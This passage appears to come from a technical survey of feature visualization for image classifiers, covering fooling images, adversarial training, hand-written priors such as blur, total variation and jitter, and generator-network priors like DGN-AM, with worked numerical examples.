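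Nguyen and colleagues tested AlexNet and LeNet, a smaller network trained on MNIST digits. The table gives the median confidence for the evolved images, with the number of generations in brackets.

| Median confidence (percent) | LeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding | 99.99 (200) | 21.59 (20,000) |
| Indirect encoding | 99.99 (200) | 88.11 (5,000) |

The direct encoding did poorly on AlexNet overall, but it still produced static-like images that the network assigned to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99 percent confidence. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3 percent on validation photographs and 86.7 percent on those it classified correctly. The indirectly encoded images scored about as high as the correctly classified photographs.

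The group also used gradient ascent, starting from the average photograph plus a little noise and continuing until the confidence reached 99.99 percent. The results were mostly unrecognizable. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step, which has much the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty, made the images more recognizable and still gave an average confidence of 98.6 percent. Simonyan and colleagues hadn't reported the confidence for their class images, so this was the first indication of how high it could be. But all three versions maximized the probability, so some of the confidence may have come from lowering the other scores.

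The low results for cats and dogs fit that concern. ImageNet has many similar breeds, so it may have been hard for the algorithm to find an image that scored high for one spaniel and low for all the others. Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that AlexNet might be harder to fool on animals that had so many training images.

The indirectly encoded images often repeated one pattern many times. When the group removed some of the copies, the network's confidence usually fell a little. This supports the idea that Simonyan and colleagues' images contained repeated ears because each copy raised the score.

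Many of the images also fooled networks they weren't made for. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4 percent of the images, but both were at least 99 percent confident for only 6.1 percent. About a fifth of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The algorithm therefore exploited some properties shared by several networks and others specific to one.

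### Retraining on fooling images

One remedy is to train the network to reject fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for them, retrained the network, and evolved new images to fool it.

Retraining LeNet with fooling images as an extra class didn't stop it from being fooled. After 15 rounds, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set, but LeNet's median confidence on new fooling images was still 99.15 percent. For AlexNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median from 88.1 to 11.7 percent.

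The retrained AlexNet's success against fooling images may not extend to static or to images made by gradient ascent. The network had evidently learned the general look of indirectly encoded images, which is easy to tell apart from photographs. When the group gave it 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website, it put 45 of them in the fooling class.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, which assigned 98 percent of the noise images to some digit with a probability above one half. Training the network on noise eliminated these errors, but changing a noise image by one gradient step fooled it again.

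### Why a high activation proves so little

Fooling images confirmed Berkes and Wiskott's warning about optimal stimuli that lie far from real images. A meaningless pattern can activate a unit as strongly as real examples do, or more strongly, so a high activation can't show that an image represents what the unit detects in photographs. Researchers offered three explanations for fooling images, with different consequences for how to interpret the pictures.

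Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that the search leaves the region of natural images. A classifier learns the probability of each class given an image, but not how likely the image is. Training constrains its outputs only near the training photographs, so the region it labels "starfish" can include images that look nothing like a starfish. Goodfellow and colleagues added that a linear model's scores become more extreme further from its training data. They also attributed the elaborate patterns in the evolved images to the encoding, since plain noise could fool a network too. On this view, the search finds inputs on which the unit's response was never tested, and the remedy is to keep the search close to natural images.

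The images may also contain only the cues that separate one class from the others. Nguyen and colleagues' starfish image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and their baseball has red stitching on white. Evans gives a similar example in *Sensory Optimization* (2019): telling zebras from horses by their stripes doesn't require knowing what a zebra looks like. If the network uses only such cues, a picture of stitching accurately shows what its "baseball" unit responds to, and we are wrong to expect a whole ball.

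People can see some of these cues. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the indirectly encoded images, each with the network's label and a random one from the same set. People picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. However, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that agreement was only about 10 percent when people could choose among all 48 labels. They also ran their own test with harder alternatives. For example, an image with a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", came with the choices volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement in this test was 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. So the visible cues narrow the choice to a group of classes, but they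 don't explain why the network was nearly certain of one.

Finally, the network may use features that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Take each training photograph and alter it almost invisibly until a network assigns it to a chosen wrong class.
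2. Give it the wrong class as its new label, so that to people the whole dataset looks mislabelled.
3. Train a new network on this dataset.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. Because a little visible information might leak into the random labels, a second version gave every photograph of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

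Ilyas and colleagues mention some adversarial examples that don't work this way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as good as the visible features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. "Invisible" may also be too strong a word, because Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that such changes can also influence people's judgements.

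### Images from adversarially trained networks

The same MIT group also changed the network instead of the search. In adversarial training, each step first looks for the small change to a training image that hurts the network most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

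Here $\theta$ is the weights, $y$ is the correct class, $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is its largest permitted norm. In the group's ImageNet experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 3, or about two brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the whole image. The network can no longer safely rely on a pattern that such a small change can create or destroy.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran activation maximization on units in the layer just before the class outputs, without an image penalty, blurring or any other prior. An ordinary network produced mostly meaningless images that often still resembled the starting image. An adversarially trained network of the same design produced images with recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs. A given unit produced the same feature from different starting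 images, including noise, and the feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Fooling images lack this agreement with real photographs, although the evidence for it is again a set of pictures for readers to compare.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized a classifier's outputs for different classes and got fairly realistic animals and objects. It helped that they drew the starting images at random from a distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so the typical colours and layout were already there. The classifier was only 45 percent accurate on ImageNet.

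Santurkar and colleagues' measurements also show that a classifier's confidence can be misleading. Their images scored 259 on a measure that rewards images another classifier labels confidently, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator. But their images were much further from the statistics of real photographs, with a distance of 36.0 compared with BigGAN's 7.4. They explained the high score by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to work on other classifiers too.

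These experiments count against the idea that distinguishing cues alone explain the unrecognizable images. Both kinds of network learned only to tell classes apart, yet one produced noise and the other stripes. Cues still affect the images, however. When Santurkar and colleagues used a different type of adversarial training on horses and zebras, the network seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and their attempt to turn a zebra into a horse failed.

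The comparison best fits the explanation based on invisible features. Ordinary training lets a network use any pattern that predicts the label. Adversarial training discourages fragile patterns, so the search has to raise the activation with features that people can see. But adversarial training also changes how a network responds to images unlike any photograph. Srinivas and Bordt (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that such networks have meaningful gradients because they are less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes that stay among them. So the result doesn't rule out that ordinary searches fail because they move away from natural images.

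Ordinary networks, trained without adversarial examples, can also produce recognizable images if the search is different. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a family of networks that match images with text. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise. They then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole image up to full resolution, and optimized all the layers together. With random shifts and added noise during the search, this produced coherent scenes. Ordinary networks must therefore contain visible features alongside the invisible ones, and the search determines which appear. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique because unrestricted searches still find patterns that exploit one network's quirks and transfer poorly to others.

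Ilyas and colleagues concluded that if an ordinary network uses features that people can't see, adding a prior to the search to make the picture recognizable hides part of what the network responds to. Adversarial training avoids this by removing much of the network's reliance on such features, but the resulting pictures show the features of the retrained network rather than those of the ordinary one researchers wanted to understand.

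## Cornell and Wyoming, 2015: the Deep Visualization Toolbox and hand-written priors

After the fooling images, it was unclear whether activation maximization could produce recognizable pictures from an ordinary network. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) argued that it could, and that the earlier priors "may simply have been too weak". The group, from Cornell, the University of Wyoming and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, included all three researchers behind the fooling images. They left the network unchanged and combined four hand-written priors. They also released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a free program that shows several kinds of picture of the same channel side by side.

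### Watching a channel on a webcam

The toolbox passes live video through a network almost identical to AlexNet and draws the activations of a chosen layer. The fifth convolutional layer appears as 256 grey squares, one per channel, each showing 13 by 13 activations in the same spatial layout as the camera image. When the user selects a channel, the program enlarges its square and shows a deconvnet projection of its current activity. Beside these, it shows nine images made by activation maximization, the nine training-image patches that activated the channel most, and the deconvnet projections of those patches.

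The top nine patches alone can be misleading. For channel 151 of the fifth layer (conv5_151), they all show human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat's face in front of the camera and to lions' faces in a photograph. By moving around in front of the camera, users could see that the channel kept responding to faces despite changes in size, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network had presumably learned to detect them because they help it recognize other things.

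Channel 2 of the same layer (conv5_2) responded most strongly to dogs' faces. It also responded to the flowers on a blanket, although its top nine patches contained no flowers. The deconvnet projections couldn't show this second response because they came from the same nine patches. The optimized images did contain traces of flowers, though a reader who saw only those images might not have known how to interpret the traces.

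The live test confirmed what the optimized images had only suggested, but it worked only because a flowered blanket was in view. *Convergent Learning* (2015), which compares separately trained networks, mentions units that respond to both wheels and faces. It leaves open whether networks learn such combinations because they are useful or because training stopped at an imperfect solution.

Video also revealed an instability that single photographs don't show. When the camera showed a person and nothing from ImageNet's classes, the class probabilities changed considerably from camera noise alone. The two layers below the class outputs were similarly unstable, while the face and text detectors in the fifth layer were much steadier.

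### Four rules for cleaning up the image

For a unit with activation $a_i$, Yosinski and colleagues repeated the update

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\Big(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\Big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $\eta$ is the step size and $r_\theta$ is a rule that returns a slightly more regular version of the image. Each round takes one step along the gradient and then applies the rule. This allows rules that no penalty in a formula could express, such as setting some pixels to zero. As in Simonyan and colleagues' network, zero stands for the average training photograph.

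The first rule, decay, multiplies every pixel by $1 - \theta$ and prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. Suppose the gradient adds 1 to a pixel at every step. With $\theta = 0.3$, the pixel settles at 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, where each step adds as much as the decay removes. With $\theta = 0.0001$, it could reach 9,999. Decay can hide the fact that a unit responds most strongly to high contrast or vivid colour, and if it is too strong, the search fails.

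Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. It removes high frequencies, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Blurring is slow, so the group applied it only every few steps. The effect still builds up, since four blurs of width 1 are equivalent to one of width 2. But blur also weakens fine fur, mesh and sharp edges, which a unit may respond to.

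The other two rules reduce clutter. Almost every pixel has some effect on the activation, so the search also draws faint patterns in areas that hardly matter. One rule computes each pixel's norm over its three colours and sets the pixels with the smallest norms to zero, which leaves the main object on a plain background. Because the rule erased the background, its plainness is not evidence that the unit ignores backgrounds.

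The last rule erases the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Testing each pixel by removing it would be too slow, so the researchers estimated its contribution as

$$\Big|\sum_c x_c\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_c}\Big|,$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours. A pixel with values (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and sensitivities (2, 1, −1) has a contribution of |1 − 0.2 − 0.1| = 0.7. The rule can leave a sparse outline of the parts that matter most. But small contributions can add up, as adversarial examples show, so the erased pixels may have mattered a lot together.

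### Four settings out of 300

Each rule helped when used alone, but combinations worked better. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results, and kept four that complemented each other:

| Setting | Decay per step | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Pixels erased for small norm | Pixels erased for small contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
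| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | none | none | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

For the "gorilla" output unit, the first setting produced a sparse set of important regions, the second produced fine patterns, and the third produced smoother, coarser ones. The unit and the network were the same each time, so the priors caused these differences in style. The researchers recommended looking at the images from all four settings together, which makes it easier to notice a feature that appears under only one.

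They considered the third setting the best and used it for most of the class images and all the images of hidden units. It uses neither erasing rule, and its decay would shrink an image by only about 10 percent over 1,000 steps. Blur must therefore have shaped the published pictures more than the other priors did.

The choice favoured images that people could recognize. The researchers also picked four interpretable images for each of the other classes. They wrote that one can nearly always guess the class from the four images, but they didn't test this on people who didn't know the answer. For the convolutional layers, they published an image for every channel, so readers could also see the less successful ones.

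Some of the new images had structure spanning more than 100 pixels, including whole beetles. None of the four rules contains any information about beetles, and blur connects only nearby pixels, so the arrangement of the parts must have come from the network. This is some evidence against one explanation of fooling images, that a classifier learns only the cues that separate the classes, though the beetles were among the images chosen for clarity. Being able to attribute such structure to the network is an advantage of simple priors over ones learned from photographs.

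### Why unrestricted images fill with fine patterns

Yosinski and colleagues suggested that high frequencies dominate because of differences between the first-layer filters. Natural photographs contain more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones. Across ImageNet's validation photographs and four separately trained networks, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had a mean activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones.

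Suppose a second-layer unit uses both kinds of information, each contributing 9 on average. The coarse filter then needs a weight of 0.1 (0.1 × 90 = 9), and the fine filter needs about 1.67 (1.67 × 5.4 = 9). Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights, so the fine filter receives a gradient about 17 times as large. Following the gradient would therefore change the fine pattern much faster than the coarse one.

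The researchers called this explanation tentative. They had measured the activations but assumed the claim about the weights. *Convergent Learning* supports the first part of the argument, reporting that mean activations vary considerably within a network and have almost the same distribution in separately trained networks.

The network's design provides another explanation. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced some of the patterns to the transposed convolution that backpropagation shares with the deconvnet. When the filter size isn't a multiple of the stride, the patches it fills overlap unevenly. With seven pixels in a row, a filter of width 3 and a stride of 2, the patches cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 lie in two patches and the others in one. If all the weights are 1 and each patch receives a signal of 1, the gradient is

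```
1 1 2 1 2 1 1
```

The unevenness multiplies in two dimensions, so some pixels receive four times as much as others. AlexNet's first layer has 11-by-11 filters and a stride of 4, so a pixel that isn't near the image's edge belongs to four, six or nine patches, depending only on its position.

Even overlap doesn't prevent the pattern. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example with a 2-by-2 filter and a stride of 2, where every pixel belongs to exactly one patch:

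```
filter      gradient
1  1        1  1  1  1
1 -1        1 -1  1 -1
            1  1  1  1
            1 -1  1 -1
```

Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient is the filter repeated in a grid. If every pixel were multiplied by each of the four in turn, its average gradient would be (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the grid would disappear. One of Herdt and colleagues' remedies does this by averaging the gradient with three copies of itself, shifted one pixel sideways, down, or both.

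Max pooling also contributes. On the way back to the pixels, it sends each region's whole signal to one position and nothing to the others, which Odena and colleagues thought caused a less regular kind of fine pattern. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the frequencies in the gradients of ResNet50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, and found that the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the signal evenly over the region, clearly reduced the high frequencies.

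The untrained network is important evidence because Yosinski and colleagues' explanation depends on weights trained on photographs. The network's design is evidently enough to produce many of the fine patterns, although differences between the filters may add to them. *Feature Visualization* also names strides and pooling as an important cause but acknowledges that its authors didn't fully understand why the patterns form.

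The gradient has these patterns because the network really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, but this seems to matter little for photographs. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first strided convolution in a ResNet34 with smoother layers trained to give the same outputs, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 73.1 percent. Muzellec and colleagues found that a gradient without its high frequencies still predicted the effect of small changes to a photograph nearly as well as the full gradient. Both results support removing the grid from a picture of a unit, but they don't justify removing every fine detail, because real edges contain high frequencies too.

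### Total variation and jitter

Two other widely used priors came from work on a related problem. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a photograph survives in each layer. Their method, inversion, looks for an image that produces the same activations in a whole layer as the photograph did:

$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\min}\; \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda R(x).$$

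Here $\Phi(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, $\Phi_0$ is the layer's activations for the photograph, $R$ is the prior and $\lambda$ is the prior's strength. The search starts from noise and uses no switches, so the content of the resulting image must come from the layer's activations or the prior.

Their main prior, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

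The exponent $\beta$ determines how the penalty treats edges. For a single row of four pixels, it gives:

| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (sharp edge) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 (gradual change) | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 (fine stripes) | 3 | 3 |

Both versions discourage stripes. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is no larger for a sharp edge than for a gradual change of the same size, so edges can survive. But on two-dimensional images, this version left isolated bright or dark spikes wherever the network's layers had sampled the image. A spike has a very short outline, so it adds little to the penalty. Setting $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. The researchers also added a penalty on the sixth power of the pixel values, which barely affects moderate values but rises 64-fold when a value doubles.

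Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, then used the same algorithm for activation maximization and added jitter, an idea borrowed from researchers at Google. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels. The grid in the gradient falls on different pixels each time and partly cancels out, much as it does when Herdt and colleagues average shifted copies. For AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, jitter gave larger and crisper structures, but it doesn't prevent repeated parts or strange colours. It also favours patterns that work at several positions, so it could hide a unit's dependence on exact position.

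Researchers can check an inversion by comparing the activations of the reconstruction with those of the original photograph, which activation maximization doesn't allow. For early layers, a strong prior made the match much worse, but for the deepest layers it had little or no effect. With a prior of suitable strength, the network usually put more than 80 percent of the reconstructions in the same class as their originals.

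Mahendran and Vedaldi also asked 13 people which of two reconstructions was easier to understand. The participants preferred some regularization to none at every layer tested, and strong regularization for very deep layers. So in deep layers the prior made reconstructions clearer with little measurable harm. Equally strong regularization may do more harm in activation maximization, because a single unit's activation determines much less about an image than a whole layer's activations do, so more of the image depends on the prior.

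The reconstructions also help explain why class images contain so many repeated parts. When the search reconstructed a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, from a deep layer's activations, it produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. The network responded to these scrambled images almost as it did to the original. Repeated ears in a picture of the fox unit may therefore occur partly because the network is not very sensitive to how parts are arranged, and not only because the prior is weak.

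Mahendran and Vedaldi printed pictures for the first few channels of each layer instead of picking the most recognizable ones. Some suggested objects or parts of objects, but many had no clear meaning. They did not find this surprising, since several channels may have to act together to represent something meaningful.

### Starting from averages of photographs

The flowers and dogs' faces of channel 2 raise a problem that none of these priors addresses: a search produces one image, while a unit may respond to several kinds. Bell peppers, for instance, can be red or green, whole or cut. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that one search might draw fragments of different kinds in different parts of the image. To separate them, they gave each search a different starting point:

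1. Run all of a class's roughly 1,300 training images through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the layer just below the class outputs.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers and then to two, keeping images with similar activations close together.
3. Divide the resulting map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximization from each average, using total variation and jitter as priors.

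For hidden units, they used the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated the unit most. The method produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. For "movie theater", it produced both rows of seats and the outside of the building. Colours and backgrounds looked more natural than in earlier visualizations, and the images usually showed complete scenes instead of scattered fragments.

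The group also used center-biased regularization to try to get a single object without starting from photographs. The method first draws a blurry object with a strong smoothing prior, then sharpens mainly the middle of the image. It reduced the repetition of objects, but the images can't show whether the unit prefers one object to several, because the method discourages drawing more than one.

### What the starting image adds

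An average of 15 photographs contains much information about their colours and layout, and the search can keep it. The clearest example is the "milk can" unit, for which center-biased regularization produced a single can without a meaningful setting. When the group instead started from an average of 15 milk-can images, which included a blurry brown surface, the result was a can on a table. The unit and the priors were the same, so the difference came from the starting image. The search may have turned the brown area into a table because the unit responds to tables, but it wouldn't have produced one there without the brown area.

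However, the search does more than copy its starting point. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of photographs from different clusters of the same class and started searches from blends of the two. The results usually resembled one kind or the other, not a mixture. They kept the general colours and theme but changed details such as the number of ostriches. A search that started from a stuffed pepper produced a whole one. For the "ostrich" unit, the search produced ostriches even when the starting average came mostly from photographs of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, so those ostriches must have come from the network.

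This independence can hide what a unit responds to. One unit in the first fully connected layer responded strongly to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. But the search kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from very different average images. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the unit responded to several unrelated things or to a shape that the photographs shared, such as a curved outline. Deconvnet projections were too noisy to settle the question. The method can keep a background that the unit doesn't need, and it can also miss some of what the unit responds to by returning to the same picture every time.

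The "grocery store" images are harder to interpret. The search started from averages of shop photographs with rows of fruit and produced images that the network ranked as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence that the grocery unit responds to displays of fruit. But the fruit was already in the starting images, and the search may have left some of it there. They could have checked by maximizing unrelated units from the same averages. If fruit had still appeared, the fruit in the "grocery store" images would have been weak evidence of what the grocery unit responds to.

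Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the improved images that classifiers learn the overall structure, details and context of objects. The natural colours and backgrounds are weak evidence for this, because much of them came from the averaged images that the searches started from. The earlier beetle images are better evidence, because those searches started from random images.

*Feature Visualization* later credited this use of different starting points with only "limited success". In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues themselves wrote that hand-written priors such as blur, total variation and jitter match only the local statistics of photographs. Averaged starting images and center-biased regularization improved the overall structure somewhat, but they added more settings to choose and the results still looked far from real. By then, the group had turned to priors learned from photographs.

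## Generator networks as priors, 2016–2017

A network trained to generate realistic images can learn how the parts of a bird fit together, which blur and total variation can't capture. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune joined Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, who had trained several image generators, and the group used these generators as priors. Their method, DGN-AM (activation maximization with a deep generator network), produced much more realistic pictures than earlier searches, but it also made it harder to tell which parts of a picture reflect the unit rather than the generator.

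### Searching for a code

A generator $G$ takes a list of numbers, called a code, and returns an image. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues used most, the code has 4,096 numbers and the image has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587. They looked for the code

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\;\big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big),$$

where $\Phi_h(G(y))$ is the activation of unit $h$ in the network $\Phi$ when its input is the generated image. The penalty on the size of the code is weak, with $\lambda = 0.005$. Both networks stay fixed during the search:

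1. Draw an image from the current code.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Pass the gradient back from the unit to the pixels, then on through the generator to the code.
4. Change the code a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat.

Suppose a simple generator turns a one-number code, $y$, into two pixels, $(y, 2y)$, and a unit has weights of 3 and −1 for these pixels. A search over pixels would brighten the first and darken the second, but a search over codes can't, because this generator's pixels brighten and darken together. The activation's gradient with respect to $y$ is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, so the search raises $y$. Raising $y$ from 1 to 1.1 changes the image from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.2) and the activation from 1 to 1.1. The second pixel gets brighter even though it lowers the activation. Real generators are far more flexible,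 but a lawn could similarly appear in the picture for a lawn mower unit because the generator tends to draw the two together, even if the lawn itself doesn't raise the activation.

The search can also reach codes that no photograph would produce, and the generator may produce poor images from them. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues computed the codes of ImageNet's validation photographs and measured the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number in the code. During the search, they clipped each number to the range $[0, 3\sigma]$. If $\sigma$ is 2, for instance, a value of 7.5 becomes 6. The lower limit is 0 because the codes come from a ReLU layer. Clipping improved the images substantially.

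They chose $\lambda$, the step size and the number of steps by trying random combinations and keeping the ones that gave the best-looking images. Choosing by activation would have given different results, because they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. The prior therefore had to make the pictures recognizable.

### How the generator learned to draw

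Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained their generators to reconstruct images from network features. A trained generator reconstructs a photograph in a single pass, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi had run a new search for each one. The most important generator inverts fc6, the first fully connected layer of AlexNet.

During training, a fixed copy of AlexNet turns a photograph $x$ into its fc6 activations $y$, and the generator draws an image $G(y)$ from them. Training then reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

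$$L = \lambda_{\mathrm{img}}\|G(y) - x\|^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{feat}}\|C(G(y)) - C(x)\|^2 - \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\log D(G(y)).$$

The pixel loss compares the generated image with the photograph directly. The feature loss compares their activations $C$ in AlexNet's last pooling layer. For the adversarial loss, another network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an image is a real photograph. The discriminator learns alongside the generator to tell real photographs from generated ones. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are based on this kind of competition between a generator and a discriminator.

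Pixel distance alone is a poor guide, as Dosovitskiy and Brox explain with a zebra pattern. If the true pixels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the generator draws 1, 0, 1, 0, the stripes are right but shifted by one, and the distance is 2. A plain grey row of 0.5s has a distance of only 1. When the code doesn't specify exactly where the stripes are, a generator trained on pixel distance therefore draws grey. Removing other losses caused different problems:

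| Losses used | Reconstructions from fc6 |
|---|---|
| Pixel | blurry |
| Pixel and adversarial | sharp, but not the objects in the photograph |
| Pixel and feature | very noisy |
| Feature and adversarial | good, with artifacts at the borders and less stable training |
| All three | best |

They also expressed the errors as percentages of the average distance between two different test photographs. With the pixel loss alone, the error was 46 percent in pixels and 79 percent in fc6 activations. With all three losses, it was 55 percent in pixels and 48 percent in fc6 activations, so the better images were less accurate pixel by pixel.

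Many images have nearly the same fc6 activations, and the adversarial loss trains the generator to produce one that looks real. If the activations don't specify the pattern of a bird's feathers, the generator fills in plausible feathers. That is useful for reconstructing photographs, but in an image meant to show what a unit responds to, the feathers may be there only because birds usually have them.

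### Other layers, other networks

Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and compared generators that inverted four of its layers. Codes from the two fully connected layers produced much more coherent objects than codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers, which produced highly repetitive fragments. The fc6 layer worked best.

This was surprising because generators reconstruct photographs better from lower layers. In a reconstruction, the code comes from a photograph, so its numbers are already consistent with one another, whereas activation maximization has to set them all from scratch. Each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the search cannot easily settle whether the picture contains one robin or four. The researchers also suggested that convolutional codes are harder to search because they contain more numbers.

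Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the pictures made with the fc6 generator that a classifier captures much of an object's global structure even in its last layer. But they had turned fragments into coherent objects by changing only the generator, which is a reason to doubt that the structure came from the classifier.

The generator, trained only on ImageNet, also worked on networks trained on other images. It produced clear scenes for an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of places. Other researchers had labelled some hidden units in scene networks by highlighting the important parts of photographs and asking people to name what those parts had in common. The synthesized pictures usually fitted these labels and sometimes added to them. A unit labelled as a television screen detector, for example, also responded to people on television.

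Pictures were worse for networks whose design was less like CaffeNet's. GoogLeNet's were worse than CaffeNet's, and those for a 50-layer ResNet were worse still. The mismatch between generator and network may be responsible, or gradients may become less useful after passing through so many layers. Under either explanation, the worse pictures don't mean that ResNet's units are less clearly defined.

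DGN-AM also produced poor images of human and animal faces, even for hidden units that earlier methods had shown to detect faces. A reader who saw only the DGN-AM picture could underestimate how specific such a unit is.

To check whether the generator was copying photographs, the researchers compared each synthesized image with the closest training photograph of the same class. They measured closeness in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no copies. This makes simple memorization unlikely, but a generator can learn to produce lamps with shades or birds on branches without copying any particular photograph.

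The method was most convincing when it led to a hypothesis the researchers could test without the generator. For example, they synthesized 160-frame videos for a network that recognizes human activities, and the frames didn't flow smoothly from one to the next. This suggested that the network ignored frame order. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, its classification hardly changed.

### The unit or the generator

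Nguyen and colleagues asked directly whether their pictures show what the units prefer or what the prior prefers. To find out, they trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each. The first 1,000 were the usual ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered versions of the same photographs:

- In the first network, they cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back in random order.
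- In the second, they swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue values appeared as different colours.
- In the third, they blurred the photographs.

They then used the original generator to make pictures for both groups of output units. Units for ordinary classes often gave coherent objects with natural colours and sharp details. Units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, depending on the network. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the pictures closely reflect what the units have learned, and that the pictures' structure, colours and sharpness don't come from the prior alone.

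The experiment rules out the possibility that the generator always draws a complete, natural-looking object, whatever the unit responds to. Although it had been trained on intact photographs, it drew scrambled ones when the unit responded to them. This also shows that it can draw many things outside its training set.

An ordinary unit may still not need the structure in its picture. Each new network was trained to tell an intact brambling (a small finch) from a cut-up one, which made the arrangement of parts important. An ordinary ImageNet classifier never has to make that distinction. If its "brambling" unit responds equally well to intact and scrambled birds, the generator can still draw an intact bird because it learned from photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi's scrambled spoonbills, which produced almost the same response in a network as the original image, suggest that this insensitivity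 to arrangement is common.

A simpler test would be to cut up the finished picture of the brambling and run it through the original network. If the unit's activation hardly fell, the intact arrangement would be weak evidence of what the unit detects. Editing the pictures could also test the role of backgrounds, which the three altered datasets did not change. For example, one could replace the grass in the lawn mower unit's picture with gravel to see whether the unit depends on grass.

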